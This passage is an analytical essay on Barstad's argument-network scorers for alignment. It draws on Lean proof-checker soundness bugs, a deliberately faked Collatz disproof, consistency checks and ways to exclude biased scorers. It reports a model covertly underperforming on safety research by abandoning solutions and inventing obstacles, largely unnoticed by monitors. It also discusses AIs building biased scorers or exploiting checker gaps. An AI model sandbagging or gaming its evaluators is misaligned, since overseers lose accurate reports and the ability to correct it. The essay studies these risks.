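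Exact rules matter greatly for long arguments. If each line of a 76,000-line proof were a node in the toy scorer, and 99.999% of reviewers accepted each one, the product would be only 0.47, far below the pass mark of 0.80. A kernel doesn't multiply doubts this way, because it checks only whether each step follows its rules.

### One contradiction is enough

A single contradiction would ruin a proof checker, because it would let anyone prove anything. Suppose the checker has accepted proofs of both P and not-P, and Q is any other statement:

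1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. P is false, so if "P or Q" is true, it must be because Q is true.
3. Therefore Q is true.

Q could be the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean has a built-in statement called False that implies every other statement, so the standard way to show that a checker has failed is to get it to accept a proof of False.

The same argument could spread wiggle room through a scorer of argument networks. Suppose the AI has a network for x and another for not-x, each scoring 0.92 under the toy rule. It can combine them with two more steps, one inferring "x or Q" from x, and another inferring Q from "x or Q" and not-x. If each step gets 0.99, the new network scores

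0.92 × 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.83

and passes, whatever Q is. Neither step has x and not-x as separate assumptions, so a reviewer who sees only one step might find nothing odd about it. If the original networks scored only 0.90, the result would be 0.79 and would fail, so here the loss of score at each step offers some protection. A scorer could also reject any network that contains both a proposition and its negation. The AI might then look for two claims whose conflict is harder to spot.

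### Bugs in the checkers

A kernel is a program, so it can have soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use it to get a proof of False accepted, but only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Checking the proof with the tool that Lean's developers recommend for dishonest submissions prevented the attack.

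A more serious bug became known within days. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, which showed that the bug was in the kernel and had nothing to do with Collatz.

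Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When the kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it built a simplified helper definition and checked that. The kernel never checked the parts of the original that were missing from the helper definition, so an invalid expression in one of those parts could lead to a proof of any statement. The developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

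Lean users guard against such bugs by running a second checker that someone else wrote. The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. Nanoda inspected the part that the kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it wrongly accepted an expression hidden there in Kumar's proof. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

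That criticism soon looked weaker after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura says nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz trick also required two different bugs, which is harder than finding one. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same kernel bug because its author had closely followed the official code for that part. The three checkers therefore gave less protection than three independent ones would have, just as three lines of argument give less support when they share a mistake.

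### Have AIs used these bugs to cheat?

AIs can find soundness bugs, and one helped Kumar exploit them. But according to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the Collatz proof deliberately in a publicity campaign for his company, so it isn't an example of an AI cheating on its own initiative. The commenter adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's AI Claude, could find the trick, but expects that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI review.

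Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, wrote in December that he hadn't yet seen an AI try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The fake proofs that *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes don't contradict this, since that model exploited gaps in the developers' tests, not a bug in Lean's kernel. The lack of known cases is encouraging, but a successful exploit would be among the hardest to notice.

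Code outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a very short fake proof that exploited a bug in how Lean cuts up text and was displayed with a blue checkmark. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Barstad's scorer would be similarly vulnerable in the software that reads networks, compares definitions and displays results, even if every prediction about the reviewers were right.

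### Proving that the checker is sound

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers and proving that one of them can't accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows how to interpret everything con-leche accepts as a true statement about sets. The proposition False has no true interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

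That guarantee holds only if the set theory behind the interpretation is consistent and the compiler and other software that turn con-leche into a running program work correctly. Mathematicians generally believe the set theory is consistent but can't prove it without assuming something at least as strong. To reduce the risk of a software bug, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in Rust's as well.

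Developers also keep old contradictions as tests. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* is a 5,500-line proof of False that every checker should reject. It exploits a faulty rule for induction, the method of proving a claim for each case from the cases before it. Barstad's operators could keep a similar collection of misleading networks and run each new scorer on it to catch known faults that return.

However, they couldn't copy the proof about con-leche. That proof works because mathematicians can say exactly what it means for Lean's rules to be consistent, and there is no comparable definition for predictions of human judgement.

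### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest public test of these defences came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a function closely tied to the prime numbers can equal zero, and it implies tight limits on how irregularly the primes are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe it.

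The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They checked four things:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
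- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in the proof with the one in Mathlib, and they matched.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including con-leche and its Rust translation.

The checkers worked on an exported file that contained only the proof and no runnable code, so hostile code in the original couldn't interfere with them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had publicly described the statement the year before the proof, so no one could adjust the statement to suit the proof.

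In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded many of the checks as they finished. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files in the proof, and Nanoda checked the whole export in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also listed the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard ones. The axiom check is essential because anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom.

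Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-handling bug found by Trail of Bits. Checkers written in other languages don't use Lean's text-handling code, so they provided useful extra assurance.

A version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this version by computer as well. The shorter proof should be much easier to study, but the longer one was already just as certain. For Barstad's purposes this is the most encouraging of the five cases, because a fixed scorer judged a superhumanly long argument without people having to trust the AI that wrote it.

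### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker can't confirm that a formal statement says what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An apparently faithful Lean version says

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

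Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Operators who asked an AI to argue both for and against this version of Fermat's Last Theorem would get a valid proof that it is false and no proof that it is true. The checker would have made no mistake and the operators would find no contradiction, but someone who saw only the statement's name might conclude that the actual theorem was false.

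A statement can also be too easy to prove. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) of discussions among Lean users, Jason Rute warns about contradictory conditions placed before a theorem. These are the formal version of a loaded assumption. If a theorem begins "let n be a number that is both even and odd", any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept the proof.

Mismatches also occur in published work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and finds that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, so this isn't evidence of deception, but a reader who saw only that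 a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could be misled.

Checking a formal statement can be hard work. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial, AI-written definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked some of the most complicated ones. He thinks the proof's existence is the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the definitions could easily have made the theorem false. That is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, but weaker evidence that an AI didn't choose definitions to make its task easier.

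Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that certain equations for fluid flow can break down, and shows that the accompanying Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the written proof may be wrong. Operators would have the same problem if they scored an argument network and then relied on a plain-language summary of it.

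Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Experts can still agree on what one important statement means, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

A software proof may also cover only part of a program. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, but that still had a bug in a part nobody had verified. An argument network that correctly shows one component to be safe could similarly mislead people who take it to cover the whole system.

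The Riemann proof suggests that the operators of an argument network, not the AI, should write the conclusion and the important definitions before the search begins. This is easiest for a short claim in a well-understood field. A claim that some future AI is safe might need definitions as long as those for the Hodge conjecture, with less agreement about what they should be.

### How the cases differ

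The metrics also differ in what people can check besides the score:

| Case | Evidence apart from the score | Can contradictory results expose a bad scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Watching the race | No, the score doesn't judge a claim |
| Coding tests | Running the program on new inputs | Sometimes, if only one output is correct |
| Essay graders | Reading the essay | No, good essays can disagree |
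| Leaderboards | Using the model for real tasks | No, the rank doesn't judge a claim |
| Proof checkers | Other checkers and study of the proof | Yes |
| Argument networks | Possibly none before people act on the conclusion | Yes |

A person can see from a few seconds of video that the boat isn't racing. When an AI argues that another AI is safe, the claim is harder to check, because the only direct test may be to run the second AI, and the argument was meant to settle whether running it is wise. Operators could test it in a confined setting, but it might behave differently after release. The argument could therefore be most of their evidence, so an inflated score would do more damage than in the boat race.

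Mathematicians are in a similar position with many theorems. Before 2026, computers had checked the Riemann hypothesis for a huge number of cases, but only a proof could establish it for all of them. The proof could do this because the rules for checking it don't depend on what a reviewer finds convincing.

Proof checkers are also the only metric of the five to which Barstad's test applies directly. Lean and an argument-network scorer both give verdicts on claims, so it is possible to check whether either one accepts both a claim and its negation. A limited version of the test works for code tests. If two sorting programs pass the same tests but give different results for the list 3, 1, 2, the tests have accepted at least one faulty program, because only one order is correct. The test doesn't work for essays, because a good essay for a policy and a good essay against it can both deserve full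 marks.

Contradictions are much easier to fix in Lean. Its developers can trace a proof of False to a line of the kernel and compare that line with the rule it should implement. But a contradiction between two argument networks might come from a step that nearly every reviewer would approve, and the operators would then have to decide which human judgements to stop trusting.

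## If no contradiction is found, can high scores be trusted?

Suppose the operators repair a scorer until a long search finds no more contradictions, then ask about a claim they can't check themselves. The best network for one side scores 0.92, and the best for the other scores 0.40. Barstad accepts that these scores don't prove the winning side true. He calls freedom from contradiction necessary but not sufficient for trusting a scorer.

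### Consistent falsehoods

A scorer without wiggle room can still be unsound, because false conclusions can be consistent with one another. For 20 logically independent claims, there are 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, for a scorer to accept exactly one side of each. None of these combinations contains a contradiction, but only one is right about all 20 claims.

Real claims are connected, so a false one is harder to protect from contradiction. If a scorer accepts "this function sorts every list", an AI can run the function on the list 3, 1, 2, show that it returns the list unsorted, and build a network for the opposite conclusion. Barstad relies heavily on such connections. For a false conclusion to go uncontradicted, the scorer would also have to reject every good argument that leads to a conflict with it.

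Comparing each claim with its negation can miss some conflicts. Suppose an AI has passing networks for A, for "if A, then B" and for not-B, but none for the negation of any of these. The three claims can't all be true. The AI can expose the conflict by adding a step that joins the networks for A and "if A, then B" into a network for B. Under the toy rule, if the two networks score 0.92 each and the extra step scores 0.99, the combined network scores 0.84 and passes. If the two networks score only 0.88 each, the combined network scores 0.77 and fails, so the AI doesn't find the conflict.

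### Does consistency go with accuracy in practice?

Researchers already use consistency to test models whose answers they can't grade. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. Each result shows that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one.

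*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could be sure of making from its predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell it a bet on each party for $0.60, with each bet paying $1.00 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.00, for a guaranteed profit of at least $0.20. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate when their predictions were checked against the real outcomes.

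The correlation is encouraging, but it could weaken if developers trained forecasters to be consistent. A forecaster could pass this check perfectly by giving every event and its negation a 50% chance, but its forecasts would be useless.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) optimised for consistency directly in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They trained a simple classifier to read a language model's internal activity and give each statement a probability of being true. They didn't tell it which statements were true. Instead, they minimised this penalty, averaged over many pairs:

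[p(x) + p(not-x) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(x) and p(not-x)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the classifier from giving both sides 50%. On average, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

However, the penalty is the same if the classifier swaps true and false. It is 0.01 whether the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9 to x and 0.1 to not-x or the reverse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features unrelated to truth can also satisfy the consistency requirement. In one experiment, they added a sentence to each movie review saying whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and chose her opinion at random. The classifier learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

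### Three explanations for low wiggle room

A scorer of argument networks could be consistent for similarly bad reasons. Barstad gives three explanations for low wiggle room, and more than one can apply to the same scorer:

- The scorer picks out good human judgement. It counts people's agreement in the conditions where they tend to be right and ignores it elsewhere.
- The scorer is intelligent enough to work out which conclusions to favour. In the extreme case, an AI submits itself as the scorer and gives high scores only to conclusions it likes.
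- Someone has written a bias towards particular conclusions into the scorer's code.

He contrasts two scorers in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. One gives a high score if the argumentation is rigorous and not misleading, the other if the network argues for conclusions its designer likes. A search for contradictions might find nothing wrong with either, and the biased scorer is far easier to write.

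What a clean search is worth therefore depends on how common reliable and biased scorers were to begin with. Suppose the operators could adopt any of 1,000 scorers, of which 20 are reliable, 20 are consistently biased and 960 have wiggle room. These numbers are invented, but they show how the quality of the search and rules against bias interact:

| Situation | Scorers that pass | Share of them that are reliable |
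|---|---|---|
| The search catches every scorer with wiggle room | 20 reliable, 20 biased | 50% |
| The same search, with rules that exclude nine-tenths of biased scorers | 20 reliable, 2 biased | 91% |
| The search misses 5% of scorers with wiggle room | 20 reliable, 20 biased, 48 with wiggle room | 23% |
| The weaker search, with the same rules | 20 reliable, 2 biased, 48 with wiggle room | 29% |

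Before any search, a random scorer has a 2% chance of being reliable, so even the weaker search is useful. But once the search catches every contradiction, more searching can't raise the chance above 50%. To raise it further, the operators have to exclude biased scorers in some other way.

### Making bias expensive

Barstad would let AIs propose scorers, but only if they build them with a function-builder, a kit of permitted parts and rules for combining them. A strict kit might let an AI choose only a few numbers in a program that people wrote. The AIs would compete to produce scorers with low wiggle room and wide reach, and several limits would put biased scorers at a disadvantage.

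One limit is on the length of the code, because a short program has no room for intelligence or a long list of favoured conclusions. The program can still call separate software that predicts reviewers' answers, and that software doesn't count toward the limit.

Another limit restricts which questions the scorer may ask the predicted reviewers. Without it, an AI that wanted to favour P = NP could ask whether a node concludes that P ≠ NP and subtract points if the predicted answer is yes. The operators could write the permitted questions themselves, or they could let AIs suggest questions and accept only those that predicted reviewers find no more suspicious than the operators' own examples. In one version, the scorer gets at most 40 questions, so a question aimed at one conclusion would replace a general one that would reduce wiggle room on many subjects, such as whether a node lists all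 its assumptions.

Barstad would also limit the information each part of the scorer receives. The part that scores a node might receive only the name of its template and the predicted answers. The part that combines the node scores would receive no information about the network's subject. A rival AI could also win points by showing that a simpler version of the scorer gives different verdicts on only a few claims, since the extra code might be there to create those exceptions.

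If the predictors are fixed, a limit of 100 characters per program prevents anyone from freely choosing all the verdicts on 820 unrelated claims. At 8 bits per character, a 100-character program contains 800 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰ such programs. There are 2⁸²⁰ possible sets of verdicts, so these programs can produce at most about one in a million of them.

Choosing one verdict takes much less space. If the scorer can recognise the claim "this AI is safe to release", a single line of code could settle the result. A length limit protects well against widespread bias but poorly against one exception, so the limits on information are essential. But a scorer that can't identify the subject also can't apply stricter standards to subjects on which people are easy to fool.

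None of these limits applies to the inside of the predictors. A bias there doesn't make the scorer longer or require a suspicious question. Barstad assumes operators can obtain predictors without such a bias and treats how to do so as a separate problem.

### The leaking bowl

Barstad compares a deceptive scorer to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons. A bowl that never leaks is usually easier to make, because the one that leaks on Sundays needs the same workmanship plus a mechanism for the exception. The limits on information make such a mechanism harder to build into a scorer, just as the Sunday bowl would be harder to make if no part of it could detect what day it was.

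He adds that deception has to be easier than honesty, not just equally easy. If the two were equally easy, AIs could build both kinds of scorer and both would do well in the competition. The scorers would then disagree about some claims, and the operators would see that their rules allowed bias.

This is a good argument against a bias that someone has to add. It is weaker against mistakes that the reviewers already make, because those mistakes are in the judgments the scorer is built on. Suppose nearly everyone accepts that an AI which behaved well in 10,000 tests will behave well after release, and rejects the steps of the correct argument that it won't. The simplest scorer then favours the false conclusion, and one that favours the true conclusion needs extra rules to correct for people's mistake. Barstad's three explanations don't clearly cover this case, since the scorer is neither intelligent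 nor biased by design.

His best reply is that truths are connected, so a shared mistake should eventually lead to a contradiction. That seems likely for mistakes about code, because an AI can often run the code and show the result, but less likely for mistakes about how an AI will behave in conditions nobody can reproduce.

### Testing scorers against each other

Operators can also look for bias by comparing scorers that are each consistent. *Tor Økland Barstad's Shortform* defines two sets for this comparison. S contains the possible scorers that do well under the operators' rules, and A contains every network that at least one scorer in S would rate highly. If an AI can slip bias into a successful scorer, A will contain networks whose conclusions contradict each other.

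To look for such a conflict about a claim x, the operators would take these steps:

1. Fix the rules that scorers must follow and the way to rate them.
2. Ask an AI for a permitted scorer, F, that has low wiggle room, and for a network that argues for x and gets a high score from F.
3. Ask for another permitted scorer, G, that also has low wiggle room, and for a network that argues for not-x and gets a high score from G.
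4. Check whether the AI has succeeded at both.

In the notation used for a single scorer, the AI succeeds if

M_F(x) ≥ t and M_G(not-x) ≥ t

For example, F might accept only arguments that P ≠ NP, and G only arguments that P = NP. Neither contradicts itself, but one of them accepts arguments for a false conclusion. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* calls this second-level wiggle room and applies the idea to any requirement that people might set for an AI's output.

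A conflict can also occur because F or G has wiggle room that the search missed. Barstad would therefore let rival AIs challenge any claim that a scorer has low wiggle room. An AI whose claim was wrong would lose more points the more confident it had been.

Suppose S contains at least one scorer that accepts only true conclusions and can settle x. That scorer accepts the true side of x. If no conflict exists, no scorer in S accepts the opposite side, so every scorer that settles x must be right about it. The operators don't have to know which scorer is the reliable one. Barstad makes this argument about functions in general, and it is probably the best reason to take his plan seriously.

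But this condition is hard to meet. Loose rules admit biased scorers, which the test can reveal by finding conflicts. Rules can also exclude every reliable scorer while admitting some that make the same mistake. The test would then find no conflict, so the operators would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Barstad would investigate this by varying the rules. If his assumptions are right, he expects the following patterns:

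- Scorers that are right about everything the operators can check also agree about claims they can't check.
- Stricter rules make scorers agree more.
- The rules that people trust most increase agreement most.

He would even let AIs explore a range of function-builders and test for conflicts between the scorers that different builders allow. He argues that the plan could fail unnoticed only if nearly all of these builders failed in the same specific and improbable way.

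A shared cause could make that far more likely. The scorers would all use predictions about people, perhaps from the same predictors, so one error could affect every scorer under every set of rules. The bug that two of Lean's checkers shared is a small example.

Agreement can also rise just because fewer scorers remain. Suppose each scorer independently has a 10% chance of taking the wrong side. Twenty scorers all agree only 12% of the time, while two agree 82%. Rules that cut the number from 20 to 2 would seem to increase agreement greatly without making any scorer more accurate. Measuring agreement between random pairs avoids this problem, because two scorers drawn from the original 20 also agree 82% of the time.

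### Can people write the right rules?

The hardest objection is that people may not understand the problem well enough to write the rules. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Like this client, people who ask an AI to solve alignment wouldn't know what to ask for. They also might not notice when they had failed to get it, in which case they couldn't improve by trial and error.

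In the discussion under that post, a critic of Barstad's plan asked why restrictions written by such people would make high scores more trustworthy, and how anyone could tell whether an AI had correctly described when humans are hard to fool.

Barstad replied that the search for contradictions, within one scorer and between scorers, would test both. He would also have AIs argue for conclusions that operators can easily prove wrong, such as claims about a program's output or about experimental data the AIs haven't seen. If a false conclusion got past the scorer, the AI that wrote the network would earn points and the AI that proposed the scorer would lose them.

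Looking for contradictions addresses the worry about trial and error, because even a client who knows nothing about geometry can see that two experts have given opposite answers. But it helps only with failures that lead to a contradiction or a checkable error. If the operators ask the wrong question, they may get a true and consistent answer that doesn't tell them what they need to know.

A reviewer of the post is more hopeful about outsourcing, because checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. The reviewer still asks how people could know that an AI that explains things well in training would also do so in alignment research, which they can't reliably test. Barstad's plan has the same difficulty when operators test a scorer on programs and experiments, then use it to decide whether a new AI is safe.

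The same discussion suggests a problem with adding more levels. The client might hire someone to check the line-drawing, then someone to check the checker's plan, but at some point she has to learn about lines. Testing the rules for scorers helps only if people can judge those rules better than they can judge the scorers. That seems plausible for a rule about code length, but less so for a rule about which questions are suspicious, because a question can look general and still affect one conclusion more than others.

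### Is the plan circular?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, objected that Barstad's proposal relied heavily on the scoring function. He compared this to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to keep their models of the planets centred on the Earth. The suspicion is that Barstad has moved the hard part of alignment into the scorer without solving it.

Barstad agrees that much would depend on the scorer and on the search for a good one. He also raises a sharper version of the objection by asking why people who trusted AIs to write functions that pick out good human judgement wouldn't trust those AIs to answer their questions directly.

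He answers that people can mark a proposed scorer on its length, its reach and whether rivals find contradictions, whereas they can't mark the statement "this AI design is safe" without knowing whether it is true. The AI that proposes the scorer doesn't have to be honest, as long as a dishonest proposal scores lower.

So the plan isn't circular, but it still requires people to trust AIs in narrower ways. The predictors must be accurate about arguments that no human has seen, and at least some of the AIs looking for contradictions must be able and willing to find them.

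### Do good arguments support only one side?

Steiner also disagreed that good arguments should never support contradictory conclusions. He thought an AI should be able to argue for something and then against it, and that people should treat arguments more as drafts than as final products.

Barstad distinguishes an argument that persuades someone a little from one that firmly shows a conclusion follows from its assumptions. He wants networks to use firm steps, but their conclusions can be uncertain. For example, a network could show that x is probably true, or that b follows from a if we update our beliefs by certain principles. He also asks what could replace human judgement of arguments, since people need arguments to interpret experiments and decide what a computer's output means.

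That reply works for the reasoning, but it leaves open which evidence to include. One network might show that a drug probably works, given three studies, while another shows that it probably doesn't, given four different studies. Both can be sound without contradicting each other, because each conclusion depends on its own evidence. To settle whether the drug works, a network also needs the assumption that it includes all the important evidence. Reviewers who see one node at a time may find that assumption very hard to judge. Barstad is unsure how far rigorous arguments can replace this kind of weighing of evidence, and he accepts that his methods would use only some of the good arguments people make.

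### Did the AI really look?

All these tests rely on AIs searching as hard for an embarrassing network as for a useful one. Barstad assumes they will but doesn't say how to ensure it. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* imagines some process that searches for the AIs that earn the most points, and warns that it could get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to the AI improves its results even though a very different AI would do better. The operators might then never find an AI that tries its best on every request.

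Competition would help. If the operators give many AIs the same request and reward whichever finds a contradiction, only one has to try hard enough. But AIs with similar training might all hold back on the same requests.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) shows that a capable model can hold back on some kinds of work. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when they were framed as capabilities research and about 10% when framed as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

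The drop is especially relevant to wiggle room because OpenAI associated it with the model's ethical doubts, which a request for the most convincing argument that a dangerous program is safe could easily raise. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, so evidence that one model tries equally hard may not apply to its successor.

OpenAI could measure the gap because its tasks were matched and it could grade the results. Claims for and against x are never matched this way, because one is false and should be harder to support. An AI might find no good network for not-x because none exists, because it isn't capable enough or because it didn't try.

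Even with matched tasks, researchers would need about 490 independent items for each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 16% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

If an AI put less effort into searching on every claim, its operators could manage the problem. In the earlier example, where one in 10,000 arguments for a false claim passes, 10,000 attempts gave a 63% chance of finding one. With only 6,250 attempts, the chance falls to 46%, and the operators can make up the difference with a longer search. Selective effort is much worse, because an AI could search honestly on 299 claims and hold back on the only one that matters, and more tests on other claims wouldn't reveal it.

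Operators could estimate how hard the AI is trying by planting contradictions and counting how many it finds. This would catch a lazy or weak AI, but one that recognised the planted cases could find those and still hold back elsewhere.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Deciding which claims to test for contradictions, and judging whether the tests cover enough of them, might well be such tasks.

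### What is a failed search worth?

Suppose the AI does try its best, and the operators test 300 randomly chosen claims without finding a contradiction. If the search would find contradictions on a share r of all such claims, the chance of finding none in 300 is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is that finding nothing in n tests gives an upper limit of 3/n:

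| Claims tested, none with a contradiction | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Even with a limit of 1%, if the operators use the scorer for 1,000 similar claims, there could be contradictions on as many as ten of them.

The limit also applies only to contradictions that this search would find. If a test with planted contradictions suggests that the AI finds 20% of existing contradictions, the limit on the share of claims with wiggle room rises from 1% to 5%. The limit doesn't carry over to stronger AIs either.

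The statistical limit also applies only to the kind of claim in the sample. If the operators choose 300 claims about short programs, the result gives no statistical limit for claims about the behaviour of future AIs. A random sample from all the claims they care about would be better, but it might miss a rare and important type of claim. If one claim in 1,000 is about whether an AI is safe to release, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such claim.

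Operators who choose among many scorers may also pick one that passed its test by luck. Suppose 1,000 scorers each have findable contradictions on 2% of claims. Each has a 0.23% chance of getting through 300 claims without a contradiction, so on average about two of the 1,000 will do so. Operators who adopt one of those and report a limit of 1% will be wrong. Barstad's plan makes this likely, because it has AIs propose many scorers and rewards those with low wiggle room. The operators could avoid the problem by testing the chosen scorer on 300 claims that weren't used in the competition.

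All these figures concern contradictions, so a scorer that accepts consistent falsehoods can pass every test. Barstad's idea of arguing for conclusions that people can easily prove wrong gives more direct evidence. If an AI tries to support 300 randomly chosen false claims and never gets a passing network, the operators can be 95% confident that this search would succeed on less than about 1% of similar false claims. This limit applies whether or not the false claims contradict anything else. But the operators can't run this test on the claims they want the scorer for, because they can't find out whether those claims are true.
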